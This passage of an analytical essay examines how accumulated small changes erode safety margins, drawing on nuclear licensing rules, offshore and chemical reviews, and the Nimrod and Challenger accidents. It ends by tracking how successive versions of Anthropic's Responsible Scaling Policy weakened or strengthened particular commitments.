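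Opportunities for a broad review could become rarer in the US. A plant there now starts with a licence of up to 40 years and can renew it for up to 20 years at a time. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, the 2026 proposal would make 40-year renewals possible, and eventually 100 years of operation. Other countries use the periodic review to decide whether an old plant may keep running, a practice covered in the IAEA's *Use of Periodic Safety Review for Long Term Operation*.

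### Five-yearly reviews offshore and in chemical plants

British offshore oil and gas installations need a safety case, a document in which the operator argues that it has controlled the risks of a major accident. The regulator must accept it before the installation can operate. The operator must review the whole case thoroughly at least every five years and send the regulator a summary. The regulator must also accept large changes between reviews.

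In the United States, companies that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals must carry out a process hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a process could cause a fire, explosion or toxic release. The workplace safety regulator, OSHA, requires them to update and revalidate the analysis at least every five years so that it matches the current process. Companies do not need OSHA to accept the result, and the rule does not require a general comparison with modern plant designs.

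A team that only updates the documents to match the plant may record a gradual loss of margin from accumulated changes and accept it as normal. Comparing the plant with an outside standard prevents this, because changes to the plant do not alter the standard.

### What the models leave out

The usefulness of a limit on total risk depends on how well that total is estimated. The NRC distinguishes uncertainty about the figures in a model, such as how often a valve sticks, from uncertainty about the model itself and about what it leaves out. Analysts have good methods for handling uncertainty about the figures. For the other two kinds, they mostly try other plausible assumptions and check whether the conclusion changes.

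Risk models can omit a lot. In 2024 the NRC had its own models for every operating US plant, but only 23 of the 67 included fires. Operators may have fuller models. The agency also acknowledges that nobody can yet calculate how an organisation's performance affects risk. If a company cuts training and maintenance a little every year, the calculated total may stay the same until equipment starts to fail more often. The measure also applies to one reactor at a time, so it does not show the chance that one flood will damage several reactors on the same site.

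A risk model can also include an engineer's mistake. The Crystal River study used the wrong power factor, so a risk analyst who relied on it would have counted the emergency generators as adequate, and the total risk would have looked acceptable even though the generators were overloaded.

The NRC replies that it never relies on the total alone. Defence in depth is meant for failures that nobody foresaw, and the separate requirement for safety margins applies however low the calculated risk is. Estimates of a change can also be more reliable than estimates of the total, because fewer parts of the model affect the result. These are good reasons to use the model to compare options, but they are weaker support for a cap, which depends on the total.

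Updating the model raises the same dispute as improving the calculation methods for a single margin. Suppose a plant's total is 95 per million years, leaving room for 5 more, and new data on pump failures lower the estimate to 60. The operator now has room for 40, although the plant has not changed. Operators have more reason to look for pessimistic assumptions than for optimistic ones, so corrections may tend to lower the estimate. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards raised the effect of such updates on the approved baseline as an issue, but thought decades of outside reviews of these models showed it was manageable.

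### Losses between reviews, and reviews on paper

A plant that makes 50 small changes a year makes 500 between ten-yearly reviews. If they use up a margin in the fourth year, the plant may run without it for six more. By the time of the review, the changes may also be expensive to reverse, because the operator has already bought the equipment and trained its staff to use it. The IAEA therefore treats periodic review as a supplement to the routine review of modifications and to special reviews after major events. A shorter interval would help, but a full review of a nuclear plant takes years, and constant review would leave little time to fix what the reviewers found.

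The other danger is that a review becomes a paperwork exercise. Reviewers can copy the last version, update the dates and conclude that the plant is safe, as critics said of the safety case for the British Nimrod aircraft. Requiring paperwork more often does not solve this. Until 2005, British offshore operators had to resubmit their safety cases for acceptance every three years. The five-yearly review replaced that requirement, partly so that operators and inspectors could spend less time on documents.

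Outside checks are a better remedy. The IAEA offers countries a service in which its experts compare a periodic review programme with the agency's safety standards and recommend improvements. Inspectors can also walk through the plant to see whether it matches the description. The consequences of the review probably matter as much as the checking. An operator that needs the regulator's agreement to run for another ten years has a much stronger reason to find its own problems first than a company that files its hazard analysis and hears nothing more.

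## How to add up unlike changes and when to restart the count

Regulators who control small changes disagree about whether a fixed outer limit makes the running total unimportant, whether effects of different kinds can be added together, and which event should reset the count to zero. A single sequence of changes shows how much the answers matter.

### Six changes under four tests

Suppose a regulator limits a plant's accident risk to 100 units and approves the plant when its risk is 40, leaving a safety margin of 60. The operator then makes six changes that each add 4 units.

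| Change | Risk afterwards | 10% of the margin left before the change | Increase since approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 6.0 | 4 |
| 2 | 48 | 5.6 | 8 |
| 3 | 52 | 5.2 | 12 |
| 4 | 56 | 4.8 | 16 |
| 5 | 60 | 4.4 | 20 |
| 6 | 64 | 4.0 | 24 |

If the limit of 100 is the only test, all six changes pass, and so would nine more.

A second test, like the US nuclear rule for radiation doses, lets each change use up to 10 percent of the remaining margin without approval. All six changes pass, the last at exactly 10 percent, and 36 of the original 60 units are left. A seventh change of the same size would need approval, as would a single change of 24 units at the start.

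A third test allows a total increase of 10 percent of the original margin, or 6 units, counted from the approved baseline. The second change brings the total to 8, so the regulator has to review it. The regulator may well approve it, but will know about both changes when deciding.

Under a fourth test, reviewers examine the whole plant after every fifth change. They first see the loss of margin when a third of it is gone and the risk has reached 60.

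The tests also differ in how many reviews they trigger. In this sequence, the 10 percent test on the remaining margin triggers none, and the periodic test triggers one. Counting from the approved baseline triggers three if each approval restarts the count, and five if the count never restarts.

### Whether a fixed limit is enough

There is a good case for ignoring the running total. If the regulator would license a new plant with a risk of 64, it is hard to see why an old plant should be unacceptable because it reached 64 in six steps. Some commenters on the 1999 nuclear rule reasoned this way and proposed that operators should need approval only at the limit itself. The Commission replied in the Federal Register (1999) that prior approval lets it confirm that the operator has evaluated a change properly. An operator that makes a mistake in its evaluation may wrongly believe it is well below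 the limit.

The question also divided the agency's advisers. In *Proposed Final Rule* (1999), a letter to the agency's chairman, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found too little justification for the 10 percent figure and wanted an explanation of how operators could use the allowance often without eroding margins. Some members were satisfied because the guideline doses capped the cumulative increase as well as each one, and some thought the concern about the figure was overwrought.

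One member, Graham Wallis, pointed out in separate comments that repeated cuts of 10 percent, or any other percentage, eventually reduce a margin to practically nothing. If the aim was to let plants approach their limits at a manageable rate, he thought the agency should perhaps say so. His main objection was that engineers had created the margins because their predictions were uncertain. Using up a margin makes sense once that uncertainty has shrunk, but he knew of no argument that it had.

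Suppose the true risk in the example could be as much as 40 units above the calculated risk. At approval, the worst case was 80, within the limit of 100. After six changes, it is 104. The calculated risk is well below the limit both times, but only the original plant had enough margin to cover the error.

A limit can also stay the same while the point of failure moves. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gave the example of a vent that lets operators open the containment building to release pressure. Installing the vent does not change the building's design limit, but the building can now open at a pressure it would otherwise have withstood. The committee wanted operators to seek approval for any likely reduction in the distance between the limit and the point of failure. The Commission left this out of the final rule.

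A fixed limit is therefore enough when engineers can measure the quantity well and know where failure begins. Otherwise the running total matters, because it shows how much protection against error has been lost. At Crystal River, for example, the margin left on the emergency generators was too small to absorb the error from using the wrong power factor in a calculation. To learn how often lost margin makes a difference, researchers could collect many such past errors and sort the plants by how much margin earlier changes had used. If plants with little margin left absorbed the errors as often as the others, tracking the running total would add little to a fixed limit.

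### Adding effects of different kinds

The six changes were easy to add because their effects were all measured in the same unit, which is often not the case for real changes. Wallis complained that the rule gave no scale for a "minimal" increase in the likelihood of a malfunction. He asked whether it meant 1 percent, 10 percent, or perhaps 1,000 percent for a part that hardly mattered to safety.

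The final draft of the industry's guidelines, NEI (2000), suggested limits for operators who chose to calculate the effects of a change. Compared with the value before the change, an accident could become up to 10 percent more frequent, or a malfunction up to twice as likely. These two increases cannot be meaningfully added. Even two doublings may not be comparable. The draft warned that doubling the failure probability of the whole emergency power system would probably make a total loss of power more than 10 percent more frequent. Doubling the failure probability of one minor valve might have no noticeable effect on the plant.

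A risk model makes unlike changes comparable by expressing each effect as a change in the frequency of serious accidents. According to the NRC, adding the average results for different hazards, such as fires and earthquakes, is mathematically correct because the hazards are independent. The agency also warns that analysts usually study the largest contributors in detail and make more pessimistic assumptions about the rest. The total therefore mixes realistic and exaggerated figures.

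Some effects can't be reliably converted into a common unit. In one example from the industry draft, a plant moves from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts, so staff walk round it every six hours instead of every four. The safety report assumes that they will find a broken pipe within four hours. Suppose the operator also shortens their training and removes an alarm they rarely use. Two extra hours, a shorter course and a missing alarm can't be added together, but all three affect whether staff will notice a leak in time. The operator could test that with a drill under the new conditions.

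The NRC asks operators for a judgement of this kind about defence in depth. They consider seven points, including protection against human error and against one cause disabling several components. A change can pass if it has no significant effect on any single point or on all seven taken together. Operators can judge this without scoring each point.

Unlike effects can be judged together even when they can't be added, provided the record groups them by the safeguard they weaken. But these judgements may depend mostly on who makes them. A study could test this by giving several teams the same record of past changes to a plant, without telling them what happened next, and checking their judgements against drills and later risk calculations. If the teams disagreed widely, or did no better than people who judged each change separately, the extra work would be hard to justify.

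### When changes interact

Adding effects can give the wrong total even when they are in the same unit. Suppose the first four changes are unrelated and bring the risk to 56. The last two affect a pair of pumps, either of which can cool the plant alone. Accidents in which both pumps fail independently of each other account for 1 of the original 40 units of risk. The fifth change makes one pump five times as likely to fail, and the sixth does the same to the other.

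Either change alone would raise that 1 unit to 5, an increase of 4. Together they raise it to 25. Someone who adds six increases of 4 will report a risk of 64, but the actual risk is 80, so the remaining margin is 20 units instead of 36.

A moving baseline works better here than a simple sum, because an operator who recalculates the current plant's risk before the sixth change will find an increase of 20 units, far above the 4 allowed. Reviewers who came after the fifth change would find a risk of 60 and might not return until after the tenth. In a cumulative assessment, assessors should therefore calculate the combined effect of all the changes wherever they might interact.

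A sum can also be too high. If two changes each disable the same backup system, the second does no further harm.

It can be hard to know which earlier changes to include. Two commenters on the 1999 rule feared that they would have to search all their past evaluations. The Commission answered that operators did not need to examine earlier changes that left the safety report accurate. This keeps the work manageable, but a change too small to appear in the report may still interact with a later one.

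The FAA treats some interactions between aircraft modifications as changes in their own right. A manufacturer may want to build several separately approved modifications into its standard design. If they are incompatible and reconciling them requires a further major change, that change goes through the usual classification.

The NRC admits that combined effects are sometimes difficult to model. It is most concerned about changes to a large class of equipment, such as less frequent testing of many valves, because such changes could make many components fail from the same cause. When the effects are uncertain, it expects operators to introduce them gradually and monitor the equipment to detect problems early.

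### When an improvement may offset a loss

Netting means letting an improvement in one place offset a weakening in another. Return to the simple sequence, without the pumps, and suppose that after the first change the operator makes an improvement that lowers the risk by 8 units, from 44 to 36. The next three changes raise it to 40, 44 and 48, so with netting, the total increase since approval does not exceed 6 units until the fourth change. After all six changes the risk is 56.

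If the regulator counted only the increases, it would have to review the second change, even though the risk would then be 40, as approved. When the improvement and the losses concern the same hazard and measure, netting them gives the right answer. It also gives operators a reason to make improvements.

Now suppose 10 of the original 40 units came from broken pipes and 30 from earthquakes. All six changes make pipe accidents more likely, and the improvement strengthens the plant against earthquakes. The total is again 56, but the risk from broken pipes has risen from 10 to 34.

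If both estimates were equally reliable, one could defend this trade on the grounds that people near the plant care about the total danger and not its cause. But if analysts had overestimated the earthquake risk by a factor of two, the improvement was worth only 4 units, and the operator would have relied on an overstated gain to offset a real loss.

The NRC sets several conditions for netting under Regulatory Guide 1.174. Changes in a combined request should normally be related, for example because they affect the same system or the same type of accident. If any change increases risk, the operator must calculate the effect of each change separately. The package should not increase the risk from accidents that are already significant, or turn minor contributors into significant ones. The package in the example would fail, because broken pipes now account for more than half of the risk.

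Another danger is that the operator keeps the losses and later gives up the improvement. With the risk at 56, the test based on the remaining margin allows an increase of 4.4 units. Without a review, the operator could remove half the improvement, bringing the risk to 60, and then remove the other half under the new allowance of 4.0. To guard against this, the NRC expects an operator that alters one part of an approved package to check whether the rest is still acceptable. Similarly, the FAA may treat removing a modification as a significant change, unless the manufacturer planned for removal when it first sought approval.

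### What should restart the count

Restarting the count at each approval has a clear justification. A regulator that has examined a plant at 48 units and accepted it already knows about the loss. If the count never restarted, every later change in the example would need a review, however small. After thirty years, the original version may also be a poor comparison because its records are incomplete or its standards have been replaced.

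The drawback is that approvals can accumulate just as changes can, as happens with chains of device clearances. If each approval restarts the count, the regulator reviews the second, fourth and sixth changes and considers a loss of 8 units each time, but nobody has to consider the total of 24. In its 1998 proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that changes under 10 CFR 50.59 were meant to maintain "the level of safety documented in the original licensing basis", yet operators compare each change with the plant as it is now.

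Keeping two figures would solve much of this. One would show cumulative change since the last approval and determine whether a new change needs a review. The other would show cumulative change since the original version and never restart. The reviewer would have to look at this second figure, but it would not block any change. For a measured quantity, keeping it takes one extra line in the record.

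A reset is easiest to justify when someone has examined all the accumulated changes together, against a standard that did not shift with the system. It should cover only the parts they examined. The main regimes meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Regime | Reference point | What is added up | Reset event | Who keeps the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear, 10 CFR 50.59 | Current plant | Nothing | Every change | Operator, with summaries to the NRC |
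| US nuclear, Regulatory Guide 1.174 | Current plant, with a limit on the total | Accident frequencies | None; earlier increases stay in the total | Operator, in its risk model |
| US aircraft | Baseline product, plus earlier relevant changes | Similar effects in the same area, such as weight | Upgrade of the standards for that area | Applicant; the FAA records the standards |
| EU railways | Existing system, plus recent changes | Recent changes not judged significant | A significant change, by implication | Organisation proposing the change |
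| US medical devices, 510(k) | Last cleared version | All differences from that version | New clearance | Manufacturer |
| Ten-yearly nuclear review | Plant documents and current standards | Findings about the whole plant | Completed review | Operator; the regulator assesses the results |

An aircraft upgrade comes closest to justifying a restart of the count. A device clearance based only on a predicate is a weaker reason, and the word "recent" in the railway rule is weaker still, since old changes can drop out of the count merely because time has passed.

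A new calculation method should not restart the count either. The operator should apply the new method to the original design as well as the current one. Suppose the old method put the plant's risk at 40 units at approval and 64 now, and the new method puts the current risk at 50. Comparing 50 with the old figure of 40 would make the increase look like 10 units instead of 24. If the new method puts the original design at 26, the increase is still 24 units, although both versions are further from the limit than the old method indicated.

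In all these regimes, much of the record stays with the organisation that makes the changes. Outsiders may therefore know that a count has restarted without knowing which changes the previous count included.

To find out whether restarting the count at each approval hides important losses, engineers could take systems that have been through several approvals and compare each one with both its last approved version and its original. They would look for serious weaknesses that only the comparison with the original revealed. If they found very few, restarting the count would be good enough, and regulators would not need to keep a record going back to the original.

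## What accidents and safety records show about accumulated changes

Inquiries into major accidents have often found a long history of small changes and tolerated faults, which suggests that losses of safety margin build up in practice. But inquiries cover only systems that failed, and many others may have had a similar history without an accident.

### Drift and the normalisation of deviance

The best-known theory of how safety margins are gradually lost comes from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes daily work as movement within three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation fails financially; beyond the second, staff have more work than they will accept; and beyond the third, they lose control of the hazard. Managers press for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job, so both tend to push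 the work towards the third boundary. Nobody has to plan this, because people constantly try small variations and tend to keep those that save money or effort.

Layers of protection make the gradual loss of safety margin hard to notice. If one layer stops working, the others still prevent an accident, so nothing visible happens. How far one department can safely reduce its own margin also depends on which layers other departments have already weakened.

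One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. His diagram of the accident includes extra equipment added at the shipyard, overloaded lorries and too many passengers, all of which made the ship less stable. Managers had also transferred it to Zeebrugge, where the berth was different, and put the crew under time pressure. The people who made these decisions worked in separate departments and companies, and none was well placed to see their combined effect. Adding up the extra weight would have revealed part of the problem, but not the effect of the new berth or the time pressure. The diagram does not include dates or quantities, so it cannot show how much each decision mattered.

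Rasmussen doubted that wider margins would solve the problem, because people tend to adapt until they have used up the extra room. He preferred to show them where the boundary was and let them learn to work near it. He thought working close to a known boundary might even be safer than relying on a large margin that wears away unpredictably. This is a good argument for keeping a running total of changes, so that staff can see how much room they have left.

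The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book on the loss of a space shuttle. Engineers find an unexpected fault, study it and decide it is acceptable. The next time it appears they expect it, and they compare a slightly worse fault with the one they have already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The people involved may follow every procedure and believe they are being careful. Because their standard for an acceptable fault loosens over time, the safety margin can shrink even if nobody modifies the equipment.

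The main objection to both theories is that drift is easy to see after an accident and hard to test for beforehand. Rasmussen relied on court reports from disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge. An investigator who knows the outcome can pick out, from thousands of decisions, the few that led to it. If an organisation has no accident, supporters can always say that it has not reached the boundary yet. Vaughan was aware of part of this problem. A Society of Petroleum Engineers column about the Nimrod accident paraphrases her as finding the same disorder in engineering projects that went well as in those that went badly.

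*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation of an organisation under pressure to improve its performance. The simulation reproduced the drift that Rasmussen described. His assumptions therefore lead to his conclusion, but a simulation cannot show how often real organisations behave this way.

### Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Publication of the Board of Inquiry (BOI) Report* (2007), a military board found that escaped fuel had most likely touched a hot pipe in a compartment near the joint between wing and fuselage.

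The government then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who specialised in aviation, to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he blamed design flaws from three separate stages in the aircraft's life. With the later events, the sequence runs as follows:

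| Date | Change or event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| About 1969 | The manufacturer fits a duct that carries hot air between the engines | A very hot pipe runs through a compartment where fuel can collect |
| About 1979 | The manufacturer adds a cooling pack connected to the duct | There is more hot ducting in the compartment |
| 1980–2000 | Fuel leaks rise from 0.5 to 3.5 per thousand flying hours | Fuel is more likely to reach the duct |
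| April 1982 | Engineers hurriedly fit air-to-air refuelling for the Falklands War | Fuel can overflow in flight |
| About 1989 | The manufacturer fits a permanent refuelling system | The overflow hazard becomes part of the standard design |
| 1998 | A review of the fleet warns about staffing and resources | Officials dismiss the warnings |
| 2001–2005 | Contractors and the ministry write a safety case | They misjudge the fire hazard |
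| November 2004 | A hot-air duct bursts on another Nimrod | The ministry misses the warning |

SPE's column explains why the refuelling system was dangerous in flight. When a tank was overfilled on the ground, its relief valve spilled the fuel onto the tarmac. In the air, the same valve released fuel along the side of the aircraft, and some of it got in through gaps between the panels. This fire needed both that fuel and the hot duct to start.

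The engineers of 1982 had little time to think about this. According to the Avro Heritage Museum's *Falklands Crisis 1982 (1)*, the ministry asked on 13 April how quickly they could install and prove a refuelling system, and they had cleared it in the air by 30 April. But the permanent version followed about seven years later, which left plenty of time for a fuller assessment.

All of these were deliberate engineering modifications and none was trivial, so the Nimrod is better evidence that large changes can interact than that small ones add up. The smaller changes were in everyday use and maintenance. The RAF flew the aircraft harder, kept postponing its retirement and had fewer experienced people to maintain it. None of this required approval as a modification, so a procedure that reviews proposed modifications would not have caught it.

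The leaks are the clearest example. They rose sevenfold over 20 years, from 0.5 to 3.5 per thousand flying hours, but if the rise was steady, it was only about 10 percent a year. At that rate, a fleet flying 10,000 hours a year would have gone from 5 leaks to 5 or 6 in the first year, which nobody would have noticed, and eventually to 35. The figures existed, but nobody analysed the trend. In his speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) described the leaks as a case of the normalisation of deviance.

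Even replacing a part could be a change that nobody treated as a change. SPE's column reports that from 2000 the RAF bought off-specification rubber seals for some of the fuel couplings, and that these seals swelled in contact with fuel. On paper, a mechanic who fitted one had restored the aircraft to its approved state. Someone discovered the fault in 2005, but the purchasing specification was still wrong when XV230 crashed a year later.

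The refuelling system also had less margin than its normal operating figures suggested. The steady pressure during refuelling was 30 to 40 pounds per square inch, well below the 110 that the couplings were designed for. But valves that close suddenly send a surge of pressure through the pipes, and later modelling suggested that these surges might have exceeded 110. Nobody had tried to calculate the surges before the accident.

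### Which approach would have caught the Nimrod hazard

Comparing the aircraft with its original version would have shown how much the hot ducting and spilled fuel had increased. But the 1969 original already had a hot duct in the wrong place, and anyone who assumed that version was safe would have accepted this flaw.

A thorough review of the refuelling system alone might have been enough. An engineer who compared the proposed system with the aircraft as it then was, and traced the overflowing fuel to where it collected, would have found the duct. A moving baseline works well for this kind of interaction, provided the assessor looks beyond the part being changed.

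Adding up earlier changes would have helped only if the record kept the relevant ones together. A list grouped by compartment would have put the hot duct, the cooling pack and the new source of fuel on the same page, but a list grouped by project would have separated them, because better cooling and longer flights are unrelated purposes.

The Nimrod provides evidence on periodic review because people examined it as a whole twice. Haddon-Cave describes the first examination in *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of his review. In 1997 the RAF's flight safety inspectorate received orders to carry out a wide-ranging independent review of how the fleet was managed and maintained. Its team reported in July 1998 that the force had too few people, declining experience and too few serviceable aircraft for the work it was doing. The concerns were dismissed in the notes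 of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus".

The team's brief was management and maintenance, so it might not have found the fire hazard even if officials had listened. But it had warned about conditions in which a trend in leaks could go unnoticed, and those conditions got worse. From 2000 the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut costs by 20 percent in about five years. Full airworthiness audits lapsed, and the ministry abolished the post of RAF chief engineer. The inspectorate that had produced the 1998 report also disappeared.

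The second attempt was the safety case, which cost £400,000 according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer's successor, did the first two phases. It left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", and did not tell its customer how many remained. One of these was hazard H73, the fire hazard from the hot duct. The ministry's own team then rated H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

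Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. He knew by then where the fire had started, so some allowance for hindsight is reasonable. But the allowance should be small, because the reviewers had already listed the hazard before the crash and only had to assess it.

He thought they failed partly because they assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. A clean record is weak evidence about a rare event. If each refuelling had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a fatal fire, the chance of getting through 1,000 refuellings without one would be about 90 percent. If the risk were ten times lower, it would be 99 percent, so a fleet with either level of risk would probably have a clean record.

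Physical inspection could also miss the hazard. In the release announcing the board's findings, the Ministry of Defence said it had examined the whole fleet for places where fuel might leak near something hot and had found no fleet-wide problem. Haddon-Cave later found that the duct and the refuelling system had exposed the entire fleet to a catastrophic fire risk. An inspector looking for damage may miss a design fault because an aircraft with that fault can still match its drawings.

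Reducing the risk was fairly simple once people took it seriously. FlightGlobal reported that after the crash, the RAF limited the amount of fuel in one tank and stopped using the hot-air pipe to the cooling pack. A competent periodic review would probably have led to similar restrictions, but the two reviews that were held show that holding one guarantees very little.

### The Challenger joint seals

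The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where two rubber O-rings should have held it in. NASA had gradually accepted more damage to the rings, though the joint's design had not drifted.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated the disaster, found that the problem began with a faulty design. NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, first failed to recognise it, then failed to fix it, and in the end treated it as an acceptable risk. The main steps were these:

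- **Early tests.** Thiokol did not accept that test results pointed to a serious flaw, and NASA did not accept its own engineers' judgement that the design was unacceptable.
- **November 1981.** On the second shuttle flight, hot gas eroded an O-ring. NASA kept flying with the same design.
- **December 1982.** NASA classed the seals as "Criticality 1", which meant that there was no backup and that a failure could destroy the shuttle.
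- **July 1985.** After a flight on which a second, inner line of defence had also eroded, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. The manager of the booster project then waived it for each flight that followed.
- **January 1986.** The final readiness meeting identified no problems with the boosters. The night before launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold could stiffen the rings, and managers rejected their call for a delay.

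These decisions went through a formal procedure. The Presidential Commission described how NASA had classified the part, recorded the damage and imposed the constraint. The weakness was that NASA, which wanted to launch, could also lift the constraint without approval from an outside regulator.

Before the Challenger accident, NASA officials judged erosion of the shuttle's booster seal rings by comparing it with previous flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, criticised this reasoning in an appendix to its report. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a third of its radius. In tests, a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design did not allow for any erosion. He argued that the damage showed the engineers did not understand the joint, and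 that they had no good reason to expect the erosion to stop at a third next time.

The first eroded ring already failed to meet the original design requirement, so a fixed baseline would have prompted questions in 1981, long before the damage became serious. Adding up the damage across flights would have made less sense, because each flight used new rings and the erosion did not accumulate in the hardware.

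A complete record of all the flights would have helped to show the link between cold and O-ring damage before the Challenger launch. The Presidential Commission's report contains two plots of ring damage against temperature. The first includes only the flights with damage, which are spread across warm and cool days with no obvious pattern. The second also includes the flights without damage. Only 3 of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F (19°C) or warmer had damaged rings, compared with all 4 of the flights at 63°F (17°C) or colder. On the morning of the Challenger launch, the air was about 36°F (2°C).

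A periodic review would have found little new. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of its Marshall Space Flight Center, Thiokol's engineers testified that they had been discussing problems with the joints, especially in cold weather, for years. The commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew of the danger, or should have known, and failed to tell senior shuttle officials or act quickly enough.

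Vaughan instead thought that the managers had mostly followed the rules and believed the joint was an acceptable risk. The two accounts lead to different remedies. If the managers held back bad news, NASA mainly needed a way for engineers to reach senior officials. If everyone had come to accept the damage, those officials might have accepted it too, and NASA needed an outsider to compare the joint with its original requirements. The sequence of waivers fits either account, and an outside reviewer with the power to stop a launch would have been useful in both cases.

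### How often small changes do no harm

The British offshore industry uses the term "creeping change" for gradual changes that nobody proposes as a modification, such as extra weight on a platform. The Nimrod's leaks and staff shortages were changes of this kind. Some companies hold workshops in which engineers and operators look for such changes on an installation. These workshops produce only a list of possible hazards, and without follow-up nobody knows how many would have led to an accident.

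The same difficulty affects any argument from accident reports. Suppose 1,000 plants have run for decades and 10 of them have had a serious accident. Investigators find a long history of accepted small changes at 9 of the 10. Whether this means anything depends on the 990 plants that nobody investigated:

| Plants without an accident that have a similar history | Accident rate with such a history | Accident rate without it |
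|---|---|---|
| 99 of 990 | 9 in 108 (8.3%) | 1 in 892 (0.1%) |
| 891 of 990 | 9 in 900 (1%) | 1 in 100 (1%) |

In the first row, plants with many small changes are more than 70 times as likely to have an accident, while in the second the changes make no difference. The ten accident reports would be the same in both cases, so studying only those reports cannot show whether small changes raise the risk. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they looked for a link between temperature and O-ring damage only among the flights with damaged rings.

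The Nimrod fleet shows roughly how long a dangerous combination can go without causing an accident. The aircraft shared the hot ducts and, from about 1989, the permanent refuelling system, and they flew with both for some 17 years before XV230 caught fire. That record does not make the risk acceptable, but it shows why people who judged the aircraft by it felt no urgency.

Cases discovered without an accident are less prone to hindsight bias. When the generator problems came to light at Palisades and Crystal River, the two nuclear plants in the first section, nobody was looking for the cause of a disaster. But these losses of safety margin did no harm before someone found them, and the regulator publicised them because they were problems, so they don't show how common such losses are.

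Little systematic evidence links the number of changes to later harm. The heart device study described earlier counted thousands of approved changes but not injuries, and the hip implant study began with a product that had already failed. US nuclear plants might have provided better data if the regulator had not dropped its 1998 proposal for regular reports on cumulative effects. Operators still send the regulator summaries of the changes they evaluate, but counting these summaries would give a new valve the same weight as a redesigned cooling system.

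Major accidents are also too rare for most comparisons. A study of 100 plants over ten years might include none, regardless of how their safety margins had changed. Leaks, failed tests and unplanned shutdowns are more common, so researchers could use them as an earlier sign of trouble. The sevenfold rise in the Nimrod's leak rate would have been a useful warning. But the aircraft were also getting older and flying harder in those years, so the rise alone cannot show how much of it came from modifications.

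## How far AI safety frameworks have moved from their first versions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first frontier safety framework. According to GovAI, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. Anthropic's is the best test of whether small revisions add up because it has the longest history, with eight revisions since September 2023, and the company keeps every version online.

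The original policy tied levels of dangerous capability to sets of safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was for the models of 2023 and ASL-3 was for the next level of risk. Anthropic would test whether its models were approaching a new level, where its commitment to pause could take effect.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the latest, the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to keep the company accountable. Anthropic must then publish the new version and record how it differs from the previous one, but this record does not show the total change since 2023.

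### Five commitments, version by version

The table tracks five commitments. Each entry compares a version with the one before it, and a dash means Anthropic's changelog lists no relevant change.

| Commitment | 2.0 (October 2024) | 2.1 (March 2025) | 2.2 (May 2025) | 3.0 (February 2026) | 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards lag | Weaker: wider exception | – | – | Weaker: only in some competitive situations | Unclear: freedom to pause spelled out |
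| Define the next level in advance | Unclear: levels redefined | Weaker: promise dropped | – | Weaker: fewer future levels described | – |
| Test at set intervals | Weaker: six months, not three | – | – | Moved: into regular risk reports | Unclear: reports may lag by 30 days |
| Protect models from theft | Weaker: fewer attacks covered | Unclear: more detail on future safeguards | Weaker: more insiders excluded | Moved: highest standard now a recommendation to the industry | – |
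| Outside review | Stronger: expert input added | – | – | Stronger: review of some risk reports | Stronger: the Trust can request a review |

### Pausing when safeguards lag

Anthropic's original policy had a narrow exception, which the critical online post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) quotes in full. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments.

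Version 2.0 replaced this with a footnote. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another leading developer put the world at serious risk by passing, or being about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. A competitor with weaker safeguards is far more likely than a rogue state on the brink of causing a catastrophe, so the new exception was much wider. Anthropic's list of notable changes did not mention it. The post's author noticed the footnote straight away and did not object to the idea, but wanted Anthropic to be blunter about the risks it would be taking.

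The main commitment stayed the same. In May 2025 Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

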